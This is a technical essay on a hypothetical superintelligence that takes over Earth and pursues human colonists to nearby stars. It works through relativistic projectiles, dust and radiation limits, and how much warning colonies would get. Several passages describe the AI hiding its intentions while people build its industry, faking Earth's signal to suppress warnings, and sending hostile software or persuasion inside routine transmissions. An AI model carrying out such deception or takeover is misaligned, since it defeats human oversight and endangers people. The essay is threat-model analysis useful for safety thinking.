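| 0.8c | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
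| 0.99c | 6.8 | 5.9 | 0.84 |

A ship that brakes at 1 g could not cruise to Proxima at 0.99c, because it would need more than the whole distance to stop. On longer trips, braking adds at most c/a to the travel time, which is just under a year at 1 g, whatever the ship's cruising speed. A machine that can survive a thousand times that deceleration would therefore gain less than a year on the settlers by braking harder.

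Engine power limits braking much more than human tolerance for deceleration does. *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) explains that, for a given power, a faster exhaust saves propellant but makes the burn longer. Braking the 25,000-tonne ship at 1 g with Daedalus's exhaust would take about 1,200 terawatts even with the tanks nearly empty, which is more than 300 times the world's electricity generation. Braking at a hundredth of that rate would take 12 terawatts, but stopping from 0.1c would then last almost ten years and cut five years from the ship's lead of about twelve at Proxima.

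Magnetic sails suit a heavy colony ship better than a small probe. Doubling the loop's radius doubles the cable's weight but lets the sail catch four times as much gas. By Gros's formulas, the 25,000-tonne ship could stop from 0.1c over the same 0.37 light-years with a loop about as wide as Earth. The cable would weigh about 3,100 tonnes and replace half a million tonnes of fuel. However, the loop's radius would be 130 times the largest that Perakis and Hein will consider for any foreseeable technology.

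Braking against interstellar gas saves fuel but takes time that settlers may not have. Gros's trip to Proxima takes 58 years instead of about 42. Settlers with a 50-year head start on a 0.99c pursuer would therefore arrive three or four years after it, rather than twelve years before. Beyond the local clouds, which extend about 15 light-years from the Sun, the gas is thinner, and the same ship would need about seven light-years to stop.

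### Projectiles that do not stop

These limits don't apply to a pursuer that only needs to hit its target, because it doesn't have to brake. A one-kilogram projectile at 0.99c carries 5.5 × 10^17 joules, about 130 megatons of TNT, or more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. (Armstrong and Sandberg's energy table gives 5.47 × 10^18 joules for a one-kilogram probe, a misprint by a factor of ten, but its total for all the launches is right.) Their one-kilogram probe, which was not meant as a weapon, has no braking rocket because the expansion of the universe would slow it on the way to the most distant galaxies. Between neighbouring stars, it would arrive at full speed.

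A projectile needs neither a replicator nor antimatter, so it avoids the most speculative parts of the pursuer's design. The energy needed to launch one fusion probe at 0.8c would launch about 1,600 projectiles. Twelve square kilometres of solar collectors near Mercury could power one projectile launch a year. A superintelligence could therefore launch projectiles years before it was ready to settle anything, provided it could build a launcher that accelerated them to 0.99c.

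Aiming would be difficult because an Earth-sized planet at Proxima, seen from the Sun, looks as small as a coin 75,000 kilometres away. The projectile would have to correct its course as it approached. A hit would destroy a city but leave most of a planet untouched, so the superintelligence would have to know where the settlers lived. A scout flying through the system at full speed would have only hours to look for them. If the scout reported to Earth, projectiles launched in response would arrive at least eight and a half years after it had passed, though projectiles following close behind it could use its data at once. Settlers scattered among asteroids might survive many such attacks.

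The pursuer has to stop if it is to search the system thoroughly or use the raw materials there. Its speed ceiling, the highest speed at which a probe can survive the trip and still do its job, then depends on its brakes. A braking rocket would also shine towards the colony. But a superintelligence could send both replicators that stop and projectiles that don't. Replicators launched at 0.5c on the same day as 0.99c projectiles would reach Proxima about four years after them and take over whatever was left. A colony whose location is known should therefore plan for an attack at 0.99c, even if nothing can stop from that speed.

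## How interstellar gas and dust limit speed

A projectile or probe has to survive the trip to the colony's star. Bailer-Jones estimates that interstellar space near the Sun contains around one particle per cubic centimetre, mostly hydrogen atoms. Dust grains are a trillion times rarer, but their total mass is about a hundredth that of the gas. This material poses little danger to Voyager 1 at 17 km/s. At half the speed of light, however, the gas would hit a spacecraft like a particle accelerator beam, and the largest grains would hit with explosive force.

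### Heating by gas

Seen from a fast craft, length contraction squeezes the gas ahead, so its density rises from ρ to gamma × ρ. The gas arrives at speed v, and each kilogram brings a kinetic energy of (gamma − 1) × c². Multiplying these gives the heating per square metre of the craft's front, which is the formula Sandberg uses:

heating = gamma × (gamma − 1) × ρ × c² × v

With one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, the gas density ρ is 1.67 × 10^-21 kilograms per cubic metre, and ρ × c³ is about 45,000 watts per square metre. At 0.8c, gamma is 1.67, so the heating is 1.67 × 0.67 × 0.8 × 45,000, or about 40,000 watts per square metre.

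The front warms until it radiates heat as fast as it absorbs it. If it radiates only forwards, its temperature T in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) is given by 5.67 × 10^-8 × T⁴ = heating in watts per square metre.

| Speed | Heating per square metre | Temperature of the front |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 23 W | 140 K |
| 0.2c | 190 W | 240 K |
| 0.5c | 4 kW | 520 K |
| 0.8c | 40 kW | 920 K |
| 0.9c | 120 kW | 1,210 K |
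| 0.99c | 1.9 MW | 2,410 K |

*The Interaction of Relativistic Spacecrafts with the Interstellar Medium* (Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues, 2016) puts the average density on the way to Alpha Centauri at only 0.07 to 0.24 hydrogen atoms per cubic centimetre. At that density, the front of a craft at 0.99c would reach 1,350 to 1,840 K, including the effect of helium, which adds 40% to the heating. Iron melts at about 1,800 K, near the top of that range, but a graphite nose could withstand the heat because graphite lasts to about 4,000 K, according to the same paper.

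A long, thin shape also helps, because only the front absorbs heat while the whole surface can radiate it. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube stays below 1,800 K up to a gamma of 12.2, or 0.997c. A cylinder one metre long with a front of one square centimetre can reach a gamma of 96, or 0.99995c, within the same limit. At 0.99c, this cylinder would absorb less than 200 watts and settle at about 560 K if it conducted the heat evenly along its length.

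Gangwar (2026), in *Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that no passive material could survive the heating. The main example is a sphere with a radius of 10 metres, which is supposed to absorb 36.4 megawatts at 0.99c. Gangwar's formula is:

power = (2/3) × π × R² × ρ × c³ × gamma² × (v/c)³

This gives 36 megawatts at 0.9c and about 460 megawatts at 0.99c, so the published figure seems to belong to the lower speed.

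Neither number supports Gangwar's claim that the heating exceeds what radiation and conduction could carry away by several orders of magnitude. Gangwar divides 36.4 megawatts by the sphere's cross-section to get 116 kilowatts per square metre, but any black surface at 1,200 K radiates that much. The corrected 460 megawatts would heat the front to about 2,250 K, which would melt steel but not graphite. Gangwar is right that gas heats a fast probe without slowing it much. A column one metre square and ten light-years long contains only 0.16 grams of gas. The advice to build needle-shaped probes is also sound, since halving the radius cuts the heat to a quarter.

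Dense clouds could still be a problem. Temperature grows with the fourth root of density, so a cloud 100 times as dense as the table assumes would roughly triple the table's temperatures, heating the front of a 0.8c probe to 2,900 K. The Sun is currently in a low-density cavity about 400 light-years across, according to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (Semyonov, 2020), which suggests that ships traveling beyond it would need charts of the clouds. Colonies within 100 light-years of the Sun would mostly lie inside the cavity.

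### Radiation damage to crews and electronics

The gas does more harm as radiation than as heat. Semyonov calculates that above 0.3c an unshielded astronaut would absorb more than 10,000 rem of radiation per second. A dose of 1,000 rem kills almost anyone. The paper's conclusion gives a lower rate, from hundreds to thousands of rem per second at 0.2c to 0.4c. At either rate, the astronaut would receive a fatal dose within ten seconds. A solid shield would have to be tens of centimetres thick if made of iron, or several metres thick if made of water or ice.

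Shielding a colony ship from the gas is easier at 0.1c. Hydrogen nuclei at that speed stop within a millimetre of metal, so an ordinary hull protects the crew. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei arriving from every direction, are a problem at any speed. Semyonov says that complete protection would take about five metres of water, and that one metre would meet safety standards. A five-metre shell of water around a sphere 35 metres across would weigh about 25,000 tonnes, as much as Millis's entire colony ship. A one-metre shell would weigh 4,000 tonnes, which is heavy but possible.

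Electronics also need shielding. Semyonov cites laboratory tests in which components commonly degraded or failed after more than 10^11 protons per square centimetre. At 0.3c, interstellar gas delivers that many in about half a minute. Over the trip to Alpha Centauri, between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 hydrogen atoms hit each square centimetre of the ship's front, whatever its speed, which is at least three million times the level in the tests.

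Higher speeds make these nuclei much harder to stop. At 0.5c, ten centimetres of graphite is enough. At 0.99c, each hydrogen nucleus carries 5.7 billion electronvolts and typically passes through about 17 centimetres of iron before it hits another nucleus. Cutting their number by a factor of three million would take about 2.5 metres of iron. For a probe with a front of one square centimetre, that shield would weigh two kilograms, a large addition to a five-kilogram antimatter probe. The estimate is very rough because it ignores the debris from the collisions. Sandberg notes that above a gamma of 1.3, or 0.64c, the collisions create new particles, so the shield becomes a source of radiation. A self-repairing replicator, however, might need less protection.

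Semyonov suggests a lighter shield for large craft. A thin disc in front strips the electrons from neutral atoms, leaving charged nuclei that a superconducting magnet behind the disc can deflect. The nuclei then circle inside a tank of liquid hydrogen or helium until they lose their energy. With a field of 10 tesla, a tank two metres thick is enough below 0.8c. At 0.99c the nuclei would move in circles more than five times as wide as at 0.8c, so the magnet would have to be much larger or stronger.

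A shield in front also gets in the way of braking, because the rocket has to fire forwards. If the ship turns round, its engines and sides meet the gas without protection. Semyonov finds that even a 100-terawatt exhaust could not clear the gas from the ship's path above 0.2c, and proposes engines around the ship's edge that swivel to fire past the shield at a slight angle. Keeping the shield in front is worth the added complexity because the ship meets gas over a long distance while braking. A probe that took a year to brake from 0.8c would travel half a light-year in that time.

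### Dust damage at 0.2c

Hoang and colleagues made the most detailed calculation of dust damage for Starshot's gram-sized craft at 0.2c. At that speed, each atom in a dust grain has far more kinetic energy than the energy binding it to the grain, so the grain acts like a tight cluster of separate nuclei hitting the same spot. The nuclei knock electrons loose, and the electrons heat a narrow cylinder of the craft's material. The hottest part evaporates explosively and leaves a crater, while the material around it melts and solidifies with a different structure.

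This concentration makes dust at least ten times as erosive as gas, despite its smaller mass. Dust would remove 0.5 to 1.5 millimetres from the craft's front on the way to Alpha Centauri, depending on how much gas and dust lies along the path. Hoang and colleagues recommend a graphite shield 1 to 3 millimetres thick. Drawing on the same group's simulations, Bailer-Jones suggests about a centimetre of graphite or quartz and expects the trip to wear away much of it.

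Nobody has tested these results experimentally. Bailer-Jones notes that there have been no impact tests even at 0.05c to 0.1c, and Semyonov explains that no machine can accelerate a grain to such speeds. So it is uncertain whether a grain at 0.8c would drill a hole like a bullet or spread out like a burst of radiation. Semyonov thinks it would more likely spread out, and hopes that after the grain passed through a thin screen, a magnetic field could deflect its charged remains.

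A crude extrapolation, assuming that erosion grows in proportion to the kinetic energy of the dust, suggests that the front would lose 4 to 11 millimetres at 0.5c, 16 to 48 millimetres at 0.8c, and 15 to 44 centimetres at 0.99c. This probably overstates the loss at high speed, because faster nuclei go deeper and spread their energy through more material. But even 44 centimetres of graphite on a front of one square centimetre weighs only 100 grams. Gradual wear would not stop a narrow probe from reaching the nearest stars at any of these speeds, but a single large grain might.

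### The energy of one grain

The energy of a grain's impact is its mass times (gamma − 1) × c². The mass is (4/3)π × radius³ × density, and Hoang and colleagues use a density of 3 grams per cubic centimetre.

| Radius (micrometres) | Mass (kg) | At 0.1c | At 0.5c | At 0.8c | At 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 × 10^-17 | 0.006 J | 0.17 J | 0.75 J | 6.9 J |
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^-14 | 5.7 J | 175 J | 750 J | 6.9 kJ |
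| 5 | 1.6 × 10^-12 | 710 J | 22 kJ | 94 kJ | 860 kJ |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10^-11 | 5.7 kJ | 175 kJ | 750 kJ | 6.9 MJ |
| 58 | 2.5 × 10^-9 | 1.1 MJ | 35 MJ | 150 MJ | 1.4 GJ |

In this table, impact energy depends more on the grain's radius than on speed. Going from 0.5c to 0.99c multiplies the energy by 39, while making the grain ten times as wide multiplies it by a thousand. Most interstellar dust is in grains below 0.25 micrometres, which a shield can absorb one at a time. The grain in the last row is the size of a grain of very fine sand, and at 0.8c it would hit with the energy of 36 kilograms of TNT.

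On a longer trip, a probe can also expect to hit larger grains. Sandberg shows that if the number of grains falls as a power of their width, a trip ten times as long makes the widest grain the probe can expect to hit 2.5 to 6 times as wide. That grain would have 16 to 200 times as much energy.

### How many spare probes a pursuer needs

A superintelligence could deal with rare, destructive impacts by sending more probes than it needs. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that an unshielded probe can survive a grenade blast, about 800 kilojoules, and repair any lesser damage. The smallest grain that would destroy the probe has a mass of 800 kJ / ((gamma − 1) × c²). At 0.99c this is 1.5 × 10^-12 kilograms, or a radius of about 5 micrometres. The minimum radius is 10 micrometres at 0.8c and 17 at 0.5c.

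The number of probes to launch for each one that arrives is then:

R = exp(d × A × n)

Here d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and n is the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. A probe suffers d × A × n dangerous hits on average, and the probability that it suffers none is exp(−d × A × n). Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe folds up for the cruise, leaving a front of one square centimetre. For an intergalactic journey of about 13 billion light-years at 0.99c, they get R = 31 and round it up to 40 probes per target.

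If one probe in 31 survives, forty launches would have about a 73% chance of delivering at least one probe. But that survival rate is an estimate for the longest journeys, and most targets would be closer.

The figure of 40 does not apply to a colony, because space inside the galaxy contains far more dust. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that this dust might make it infeasible to launch directly from the Sun to other galaxies. But a nearby colony is at most a hundred-millionth as far away as their most distant targets, and the shorter distance may or may not make up for the extra dust. That depends on how common grains above about 5 micrometres are, and estimates differ enormously.

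Estimates of the chance that a spacecraft will hit a large dust grain differ widely. Hoang and colleagues calculate that a grain of 15 micrometres would destroy a one-gram craft at 0.2c. With the standard size distribution, which cuts off steeply above 0.25 micrometres, the chance of hitting such a grain on the way to Alpha Centauri is about 1 in 10^50. But the Ulysses and Galileo spacecraft found many micrometre-sized grains flowing into the solar system, and radar surveys have reported interstellar grains of 10 to 30 micrometres. Using a flux based on such measurements, Hoang and colleagues estimate the chance of hitting a grain above 10 micrometres at 8 in 100 million.

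The flux of grains above 5 micrometres is about 2.7 × 10^-5 per square centimetre per year. Dividing this by the speed at which the grains drift into the solar system, roughly 26 km/s or 8 × 10^13 centimetres a year, gives a density of around 300 grains per million cubic kilometres. This is probably too high, because grains between 5 and 10 micrometres would then make up about a sixth of all interstellar dust, given Sandberg's figure for the total.

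Hoang and colleagues extend a model of dust in the outer solar system as far as Alpha Centauri. It gives a lower estimate, averaging about 30 grains per million cubic kilometres over the trip. The model describes the Sun's debris, so it is weak evidence about the space between stars, but it provides a middle case.

A probe with a frontal area of one square centimetre sweeps through 9,460 cubic kilometres of space over ten light-years. The next table gives the average number of dangerous hits it would take at 0.99c and the number of launches needed for each arrival.

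| Grains above 5 micrometres, per million km³ | Hits in 10 light-years | Launches per arrival | Hits in 100 light-years | Launches per arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 13,000 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 17 | 28 | 2 trillion |

At ten light-years, sending spare probes solves the problem in every row of the table. Even in the dustiest case, 76 launches would give a 99% chance that at least one probe arrives. At 100 light-years, a threefold increase in dust raises the number of launches needed from 13,000 to 2 trillion. Sandberg describes this as a nearly binary constraint. A few spares are enough up to a distance of 1/(A × n), but well beyond it the number needed becomes enormous. That distance is 35 light-years in the second row and 3.5 in the last.

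By Armstrong and Sandberg's accounting, a finished Dyson swarm could power two trillion antimatter probes in about 30 hours, so that many launches might be possible. But the superintelligence would first have to finish the swarm, and all those probes would go toward reaching a single star. It could instead cross the distance in ten hops of ten light-years, with 17 launches per hop, though it would lose time rebuilding at every stop.

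Travelling more slowly would usually be easier. A slower probe can survive heavier grains, and these are rarer, since the measured flux falls slightly faster than in inverse proportion to grain mass. Over 100 light-years in the dustiest case, the same narrow probe needs 2 trillion launches per arrival at 0.99c, 12 at 0.8c and fewer than two at 0.5c.

### Sandberg's dust limit

Sandberg approaches the problem from the other side, by fixing the size of the grain and asking how fast a probe can go. The total energy of its chemical bonds limits what it can withstand:

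highest gamma = 1 + k × m / (m_dust × c²)

Here m is the probe's mass, m_dust is the grain's mass, and k is the energy needed to break every bond in a kilogram of diamond, 66 megajoules. Sandberg chooses a grain of 2.5 micrograms as a plausible hazard, the mass in the last row of the energy table. Breaking every bond in a five-kilogram probe would take 330 megajoules, and the grain's rest energy is 225 megajoules. The highest gamma is therefore 1 + 330/225 = 2.47, or 0.91c. Sandberg also plots a stricter limit, at which the impact delivers a tenth of the bond energy.

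| Probe's mass | Speed at which the grain could break every bond | Speed at a tenth of that energy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 0.13c | 0.04c |
| 1 kilogram | 0.63c | 0.24c |
| 5 kilograms | 0.91c | 0.49c |
| 15 tonnes | Above 0.9999c | Above 0.9999c |

The stricter column is more realistic, because a probe would stop working long before it vaporised. Even a tenth of the bond energy is 6.6 megajoules per kilogram, more than TNT releases. Armstrong and Sandberg's grenade releases much less, only 0.16 megajoules per kilogram of the five-kilogram probe.

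These limits, which look severe for light probes, apply only if a probe hits such a grain. If the measured flux law extends to grains of 2.5 micrograms, the dustiest case has about one of them in every ten million cubic kilometres. A probe with a frontal area of one square centimetre would then have a 1% chance of hitting one over 100 light-years. A superintelligence could therefore send narrow probes faster than the limit and accept occasional losses.

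Sandberg's limit barely affects heavy probes, but they're wider, so they get hit far more often. Suppose the 15-tonne fusion probe has the density of water and is ten metres long. Its front then measures 1.5 square metres, and on a flight to Proxima at 0.8c it would take about 160 impacts of at least 800 kilojoules in the middle case and 1,600 in the dustiest. In the dustiest case it would also meet about six sand-sized grains. None of these impacts would vaporise the probe, but a single one could easily wreck a fuel tank or the engine, so the shield has to stop them all.

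### Which speeds look sound

Three changes raise the speed ceiling, and the pursuer can combine them. One is a slimmer shape, which reduces both the heat and the number of hits. Stretching the fusion probe from ten metres to a hundred would cut its impacts at Proxima to a tenth. *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* describes sails four metres wide that would fly edge-on at 0.2c, with less than a hundredth of their face-on frontal area.

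Shields help most against frequent, small impacts. The sails' leading edge has a thin sheet of diamond in front of two centimetres of aerogel, a very light solid foam, and contains no electronics. Hoang and colleagues mention placing a thin foil some distance ahead of the craft to burst grains before they reach the craft. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest adding a magnetic field to deflect the pieces. Semyonov proposes a layer of ice that refreezes where dust wears it away. Pushing grains aside looks less promising. Hoang and colleagues calculate that electric repulsion is far too weak, and a laser on a slender craft points almost straight at the grains, so it hardly moves them sideways.

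Spare craft replace those lost to impacts that the shield cannot stop. The sail mission would launch 1,000 craft, of which only 300 are assumed to remain after the flyby. The losses include craft sacrificed on purpose.

The next table considers gas and dust only, and takes the engines and brakes for granted.

| Probe | Speed | Up to 10 light-years | At 100 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35-tonne fission probe | 0.5c | Sound with a solid shield | Sound with a thicker shield |
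| 15-tonne fusion probe | 0.8c | Plausible with a heavy shield | Doubtful if large grains are common |
| 5-kilogram antimatter probe, very slim | 0.8c | Sound with a few spares | Sound with a few dozen spares |
| The same probe | 0.99c | Plausible with up to about 75 spares | Plausible only if large grains are rare |

The fission probe's uranium fuel is 19 times as dense as water, so a 35-tonne probe ten metres long could expose only 0.2 square metres to oncoming dust. In the dustiest case, a probe travelling to Proxima at 0.5c would take about 40 impacts above 800 kilojoules.

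At 0.99c, radiation threatens a probe more than dust does over short distances. Sending spare probes does not help, because every probe receives nearly the same dose. If the shielding needs tens of kilograms instead of two, the antimatter probe would have to be much heavier or fly more slowly. The one-kilogram projectiles that do not brake have the same problem, because their guidance must survive the radiation for them to hit anything.

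At 0.1c, the settlers' ship faces much gentler conditions, but the settlers cannot rely on spare ships unless people are willing to lose whole crews. In the dustiest case, a ship with a frontal area of 1,000 square metres would hit about 4,000 sand-sized grains on the way to Proxima, or one every four days. Each impact would release 1.1 megajoules, equivalent to 270 grams of TNT, so the ship would need a thick outer shield and regular repairs.

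A pursuer heading for a colony at Proxima can avoid the worst of these problems by traveling at 0.8c instead of 0.99c, which adds only a year to the trip and cuts the energy of every impact to about a ninth.

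## How much warning a colony would get

Flying at 0.8c instead of 0.99c would also give the settlers more time to see the pursuer coming. Light from the launch reaches the colony before the probe does, and the warning time (W) is the difference between the two journeys. Light takes D/c years to cover the distance D, and the probe takes D/v2 years:

W = D × (1/v2 − 1/c)

Light takes one year to travel a light-year. A superintelligence expanding at 0.8c takes 1.25 years, so the settlers get a quarter of a year of warning for every light-year of distance.

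| Distance (light-years) | 0.5c | 0.8c | 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 4.25 years | 1.1 years | 16 days |
| 10 | 10 years | 2.5 years | 37 days |
| 100 | 100 years | 25 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 250 years | 10 years |

A probe at 0.99c travels just behind the light from its launch. By the time settlers at Proxima see the launch, the probe has already covered 99% of the distance. A ship still in flight gets little more warning. If it is 5 light-years out and travelling at 0.1c when a 0.99c pursuer leaves, its crew sees the launch about 23 days before the pursuer catches up.

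These figures are for a probe that arrives at full speed. Braking delays the arrival and so lengthens the warning. A probe that slows from 0.99c at ten times Earth's gravity (10 g) arrives a month later, which would give settlers at Proxima 47 days of warning instead of 16.

### News of the takeover

The superintelligence takes over Earth B years before it launches anything, so news of the takeover gives a longer warning:

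W = B + D × (1/v2 − 1/c)

With a build-up time of ten years, settlers at Proxima would have 14 years' warning of a pursuer travelling at 0.5c, 11 years at 0.8c and 10 years at 0.99c. At 0.99c, nearly all the warning comes from the build-up time, so even a colony 100 light-years away would have only 11 years.

People on Earth might manage to send a warning. If they didn't, the settlers might notice that Earth's radio transmissions had stopped. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away the best radio telescopes of the near future could detect Earth's present transmissions. They could detect the world's mobile-phone networks from 4.0 light-years away, just short of Proxima. They could detect NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicates with distant spacecraft, from 65 light-years, and the radar that astronomers use to study asteroids and planets from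 12,000 light-years.

The Deep Space Network figure looks far too low. The calculation gives a 400-kilowatt transmitter on a 70-metre dish an effective power of 965 megawatts, but a dish that size should produce several hundred gigawatts. That would extend the range to roughly 2,000 light-years. However, both the network and the radar send narrow beams at particular targets, so a colony would rarely be in their path and could conclude little from not hearing them. Settlers would do better to agree on a regular signal before they left, although its loss could mean either that Earth had fallen or that a transmitter had broken.

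A superintelligence could remove this warning by continuing to send the signal. A secret code would not help much, because whoever controls Earth could probably get it from the people or machines that keep it. The superintelligence could also hide its intentions while people built its industry for it. The takeover might then come only months before the launch, so even an honest report of it would give the colony little extra warning.

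New industry in space is harder to hide, but a pursuit doesn't need much of it. Solar collectors covering 19,000 square kilometres could power one fusion probe a year, and they would block at most one part in 80 million of the Sun's disc. A finished Dyson swarm would visibly dim the Sun, but the first probes could be well on their way by then.

### Light from a launch laser

If the takeover stays hidden, the settlers have to spot the launch itself. Most research on how to do this comes from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), where astronomers have asked what alien spacecraft would look like from a distance.

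A laser launch can be extremely bright. Guillochon and Loeb (2026), in *Optical Flashes from Beam-Driven Light Sails*, modelled a 1.5-terawatt laser array that pushes a one-tonne craft at 1 g to 400 km/s. Small timing errors among its thousands of emitters send about 5% of the power, 80 gigawatts, past the sail. The Roman Space Telescope, which NASA launched in August 2026, could detect this stray light from anywhere in the galaxy if the beam pointed at it. *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search* (2025) concludes that even 40-centimetre telescopes could detect a laser aimed at them from the nearest galaxies.

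A lighter probe makes the launch fainter because the power needed is proportional to the mass. By Guillochon and Loeb's formula, pushing a five-kilogram probe at 1 g takes about 7 gigawatts, of which 0.4 gigawatts would miss the sail. A 30-gram craft takes 44 megawatts, of which 2.4 megawatts would miss. Both the power and the leakage rise in proportion to acceleration, and a probe bound for 0.99c would probably need to accelerate harder to reach full speed while the laser could still focus on it. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) notes that once the beam has spread wider than the sail, the light that misses is visible over interstellar distances. But Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Search for Technosignatures* that a beam that matched its sail perfectly would leave nothing to detect.

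Even a bright beam may miss the colony. Benford and Benford (2016), in *Power Beaming Leakage Radiation as a SETI Observable*, explain that the launcher has to aim at where the target star will be when the craft arrives. Stars typically move at about 20 km/s relative to their neighbours, and the beam is so narrow that people in the target system generally cannot see it. One design in their survey uses a 100-terawatt laser to accelerate a craft to 0.5c, and its beam would be only about 800 kilometres wide at Proxima.

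The size of the miss follows from the warning time. The light passes through the place where the colony's star will be W years later, so it misses by the distance the star moves sideways in that time:

miss = star's sideways speed × W

If Proxima moves sideways at 20 km/s, light from the launch of a probe travelling there at 0.5c misses the star by 2.7 billion kilometres, about 18 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. The light misses by 4.5 Earth-Sun distances if the probe travels at 0.8c, and by less than a fifth of one at 0.99c. Settlers could therefore station telescopes along their star's future path, where the beam will pass. But the superintelligence could aim slightly to one side and have the probe correct its course on the way.

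A superintelligence could also launch probes with an electromagnetic gun instead of lasers, so that no beam points toward the target. If the gun wasted as much energy as it gave a fusion probe launched at 0.8c and shed the heat over a year, it would radiate about 30 terawatts. That is less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output, so settlers can't count on seeing a launch.

### The glow of a probe in flight

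The next chance is to spot the probe on its way. Gas heats a fast probe and makes it glow, and Hoang and Loeb (2020), in *Detectability of Thermal Emission from Sub-Relativistic Objects*, calculated how well the James Webb Space Telescope could detect this glow. At 100 astronomical units (AU), or 100 times the distance from Earth to the Sun, an object moving at 0.1c would have to be about 400 metres across for the telescope to detect it, though the paper's abstract says 100 metres. At 1 AU, where sunlight and the solar wind provide most of the heat, 50 centimetres would be enough.

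None of these distances gives useful warning. Light takes 14 hours to cross 100 AU. A colony that saw a probe at that distance would have 14 hours before it arrived if the probe was travelling at 0.5c, three and a half hours at 0.8c and eight minutes at 0.99c. To get a day's warning of a 0.99c probe, the colony would have to see it when it was 17,000 AU away.

Faster probes are easier to see from the front. They run hotter, and relativity concentrates their light in the direction of travel, which *Novel Technosignatures* (2020) calls the headlight effect. For a source that shines equally in all directions, the total brightness seen from straight ahead grows by this factor:

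((1 + v/c) / (1 − v/c))²

Brightness increases by a factor of 9 at 0.5c, 81 at 0.8c and about 40,000 at 0.99c. Since brightness falls with the square of distance, the increase at 0.99c extends the detection range 200 times. But a five-kilogram antimatter probe might be only a centimetre wide, a fiftieth of the smallest object that Hoang and Loeb's telescope could see at 1 AU. Scaling roughly from that limit, the telescope could detect the probe about 4 AU away at 0.99c, which would give 20 seconds of warning.

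A fast craft also reflects the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. In *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015) calculated what an observer slightly to one side of its path would see. At 0.95c or 0.99c, the reflected radiation would brighten quickly while its apparent temperature dropped, a pattern they expect from no natural source. At 0.64c the pattern is much weaker. They give no detection range, but a small probe would reflect almost nothing. At 0.99c, a front surface of one square centimetre would receive less than a tenth of a microwatt of background radiation, as measured on board, while interstellar gas would heat it with nearly 200 watts.

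Radar is a little more promising, since the settlers could choose how much power to transmit. *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed* (2017) found that a craft returns a far stronger echo when it approaches than when it recedes. But an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, and a probe a centimetre wide is a very poor target.

### The braking burn

A probe that stops has to fire its rocket toward the colony. Light from the start of the burn has to cover the braking distance, which is (gamma − 1) × c²/a, while the probe needs gamma × v/a years to stop. Subtracting the light's travel time from the probe's gives the warning:

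warning from braking = (c/a) × (1 − gamma × (1 − v/c))

At 1 g, c/a is 0.97 years. For a probe at 0.99c, gamma is 7.09 and the bracketed term is 0.93, so the light arrives 0.9 years before the probe stops.

| Speed before braking | 1 g | 10 g | 100 g | 1,000 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 150 days | 15 days | 36 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 0.8c | 236 days | 24 days | 2.4 days | 5.7 hours |
| 0.99c | 330 days | 33 days | 3.3 days | 7.9 hours |

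At a given deceleration, the braking burn of a probe traveling at 0.99c gives more than twice as much warning as that of a probe at 0.5c, because the faster probe starts braking much farther out. The warning doesn't depend on the colony's distance from Earth, so a colony 1,000 light-years away gets no more than one at Proxima, provided the trip leaves room for the burn. Braking twice as hard halves the warning, so a superintelligence that wanted surprise would brake as hard as its engines allowed. A projectile that never brakes doesn't give this warning at all.

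Whether anyone could see the burn depends on its power. *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions* (2022) summarises Robert Zubrin's study of how visible large starships would be. Gamma rays from their engines would probably be undetectable, but visible light could be detected from up to hundreds of light-years away. According to *Novel Technosignatures*, a ship emitting 120,000 terawatts of visible light could be seen from 300 light-years away.

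The probes are much smaller than Zubrin's ships. A 15-tonne fusion probe braking at 1 g from 0.8c would start with an engine power of about 1.7 terawatts. If 1% of this came out as visible light, scaling down from Zubrin's ship and adding the headlight effect gives a detection range of about one light-year. The burn would begin 0.65 light-years from the colony, so the settlers could just see it start.

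However, the settlers would have to look almost straight at the Sun. A probe flying directly from Earth to Proxima would appear within a few arcseconds of the Sun, which would be about six trillion times brighter. The settlers could avoid the glare by placing telescopes far to one side of the probe's path. From a telescope 100 AU off the path, the burn would appear about seven arcminutes from the Sun, a quarter of the Moon's width as seen from Earth.

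An antimatter probe is harder to see. Braking at 1 g from 0.99c, it would initially release about 17 gigawatts, much of it as gamma rays. On the same 1% assumption, settlers would not detect it until near the end of the burn, when it was about 70 AU away and some 16 days from stopping. After that, only a 30-gram replicator would remain, and it would look like any other pebble. If it were three centimetres across, the James Webb telescope could detect it from perhaps nine million kilometres, based on Hoang and Loeb's figure for 1 AU.

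Braking could also show a superintelligence where the settlers had stopped. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012) reports Zubrin's estimate that an orbiting antenna six kilometres wide could detect a fusion starship from 400 light-years away as it used a magnetic sail to slow from 0.1c. The sail gives off radio waves at about 12 kilohertz, and their frequency falls as the ship slows. A colony ship might use such a sail, but a fast pursuer probably can't.

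### Messages as an attack

A message would reach a colony sooner than any probe sent at the same time. With v2 equal to c, the warning formula gives zero, so hostile software or persuasion would arrive together with the first news of the takeover. The superintelligence would need no probe or launcher for such an attack and would not have to wait B years to send it. The attack could even arrive before the news, hidden in ordinary transmissions from Earth, such as the medical research, machine designs and software updates that a young colony would want.

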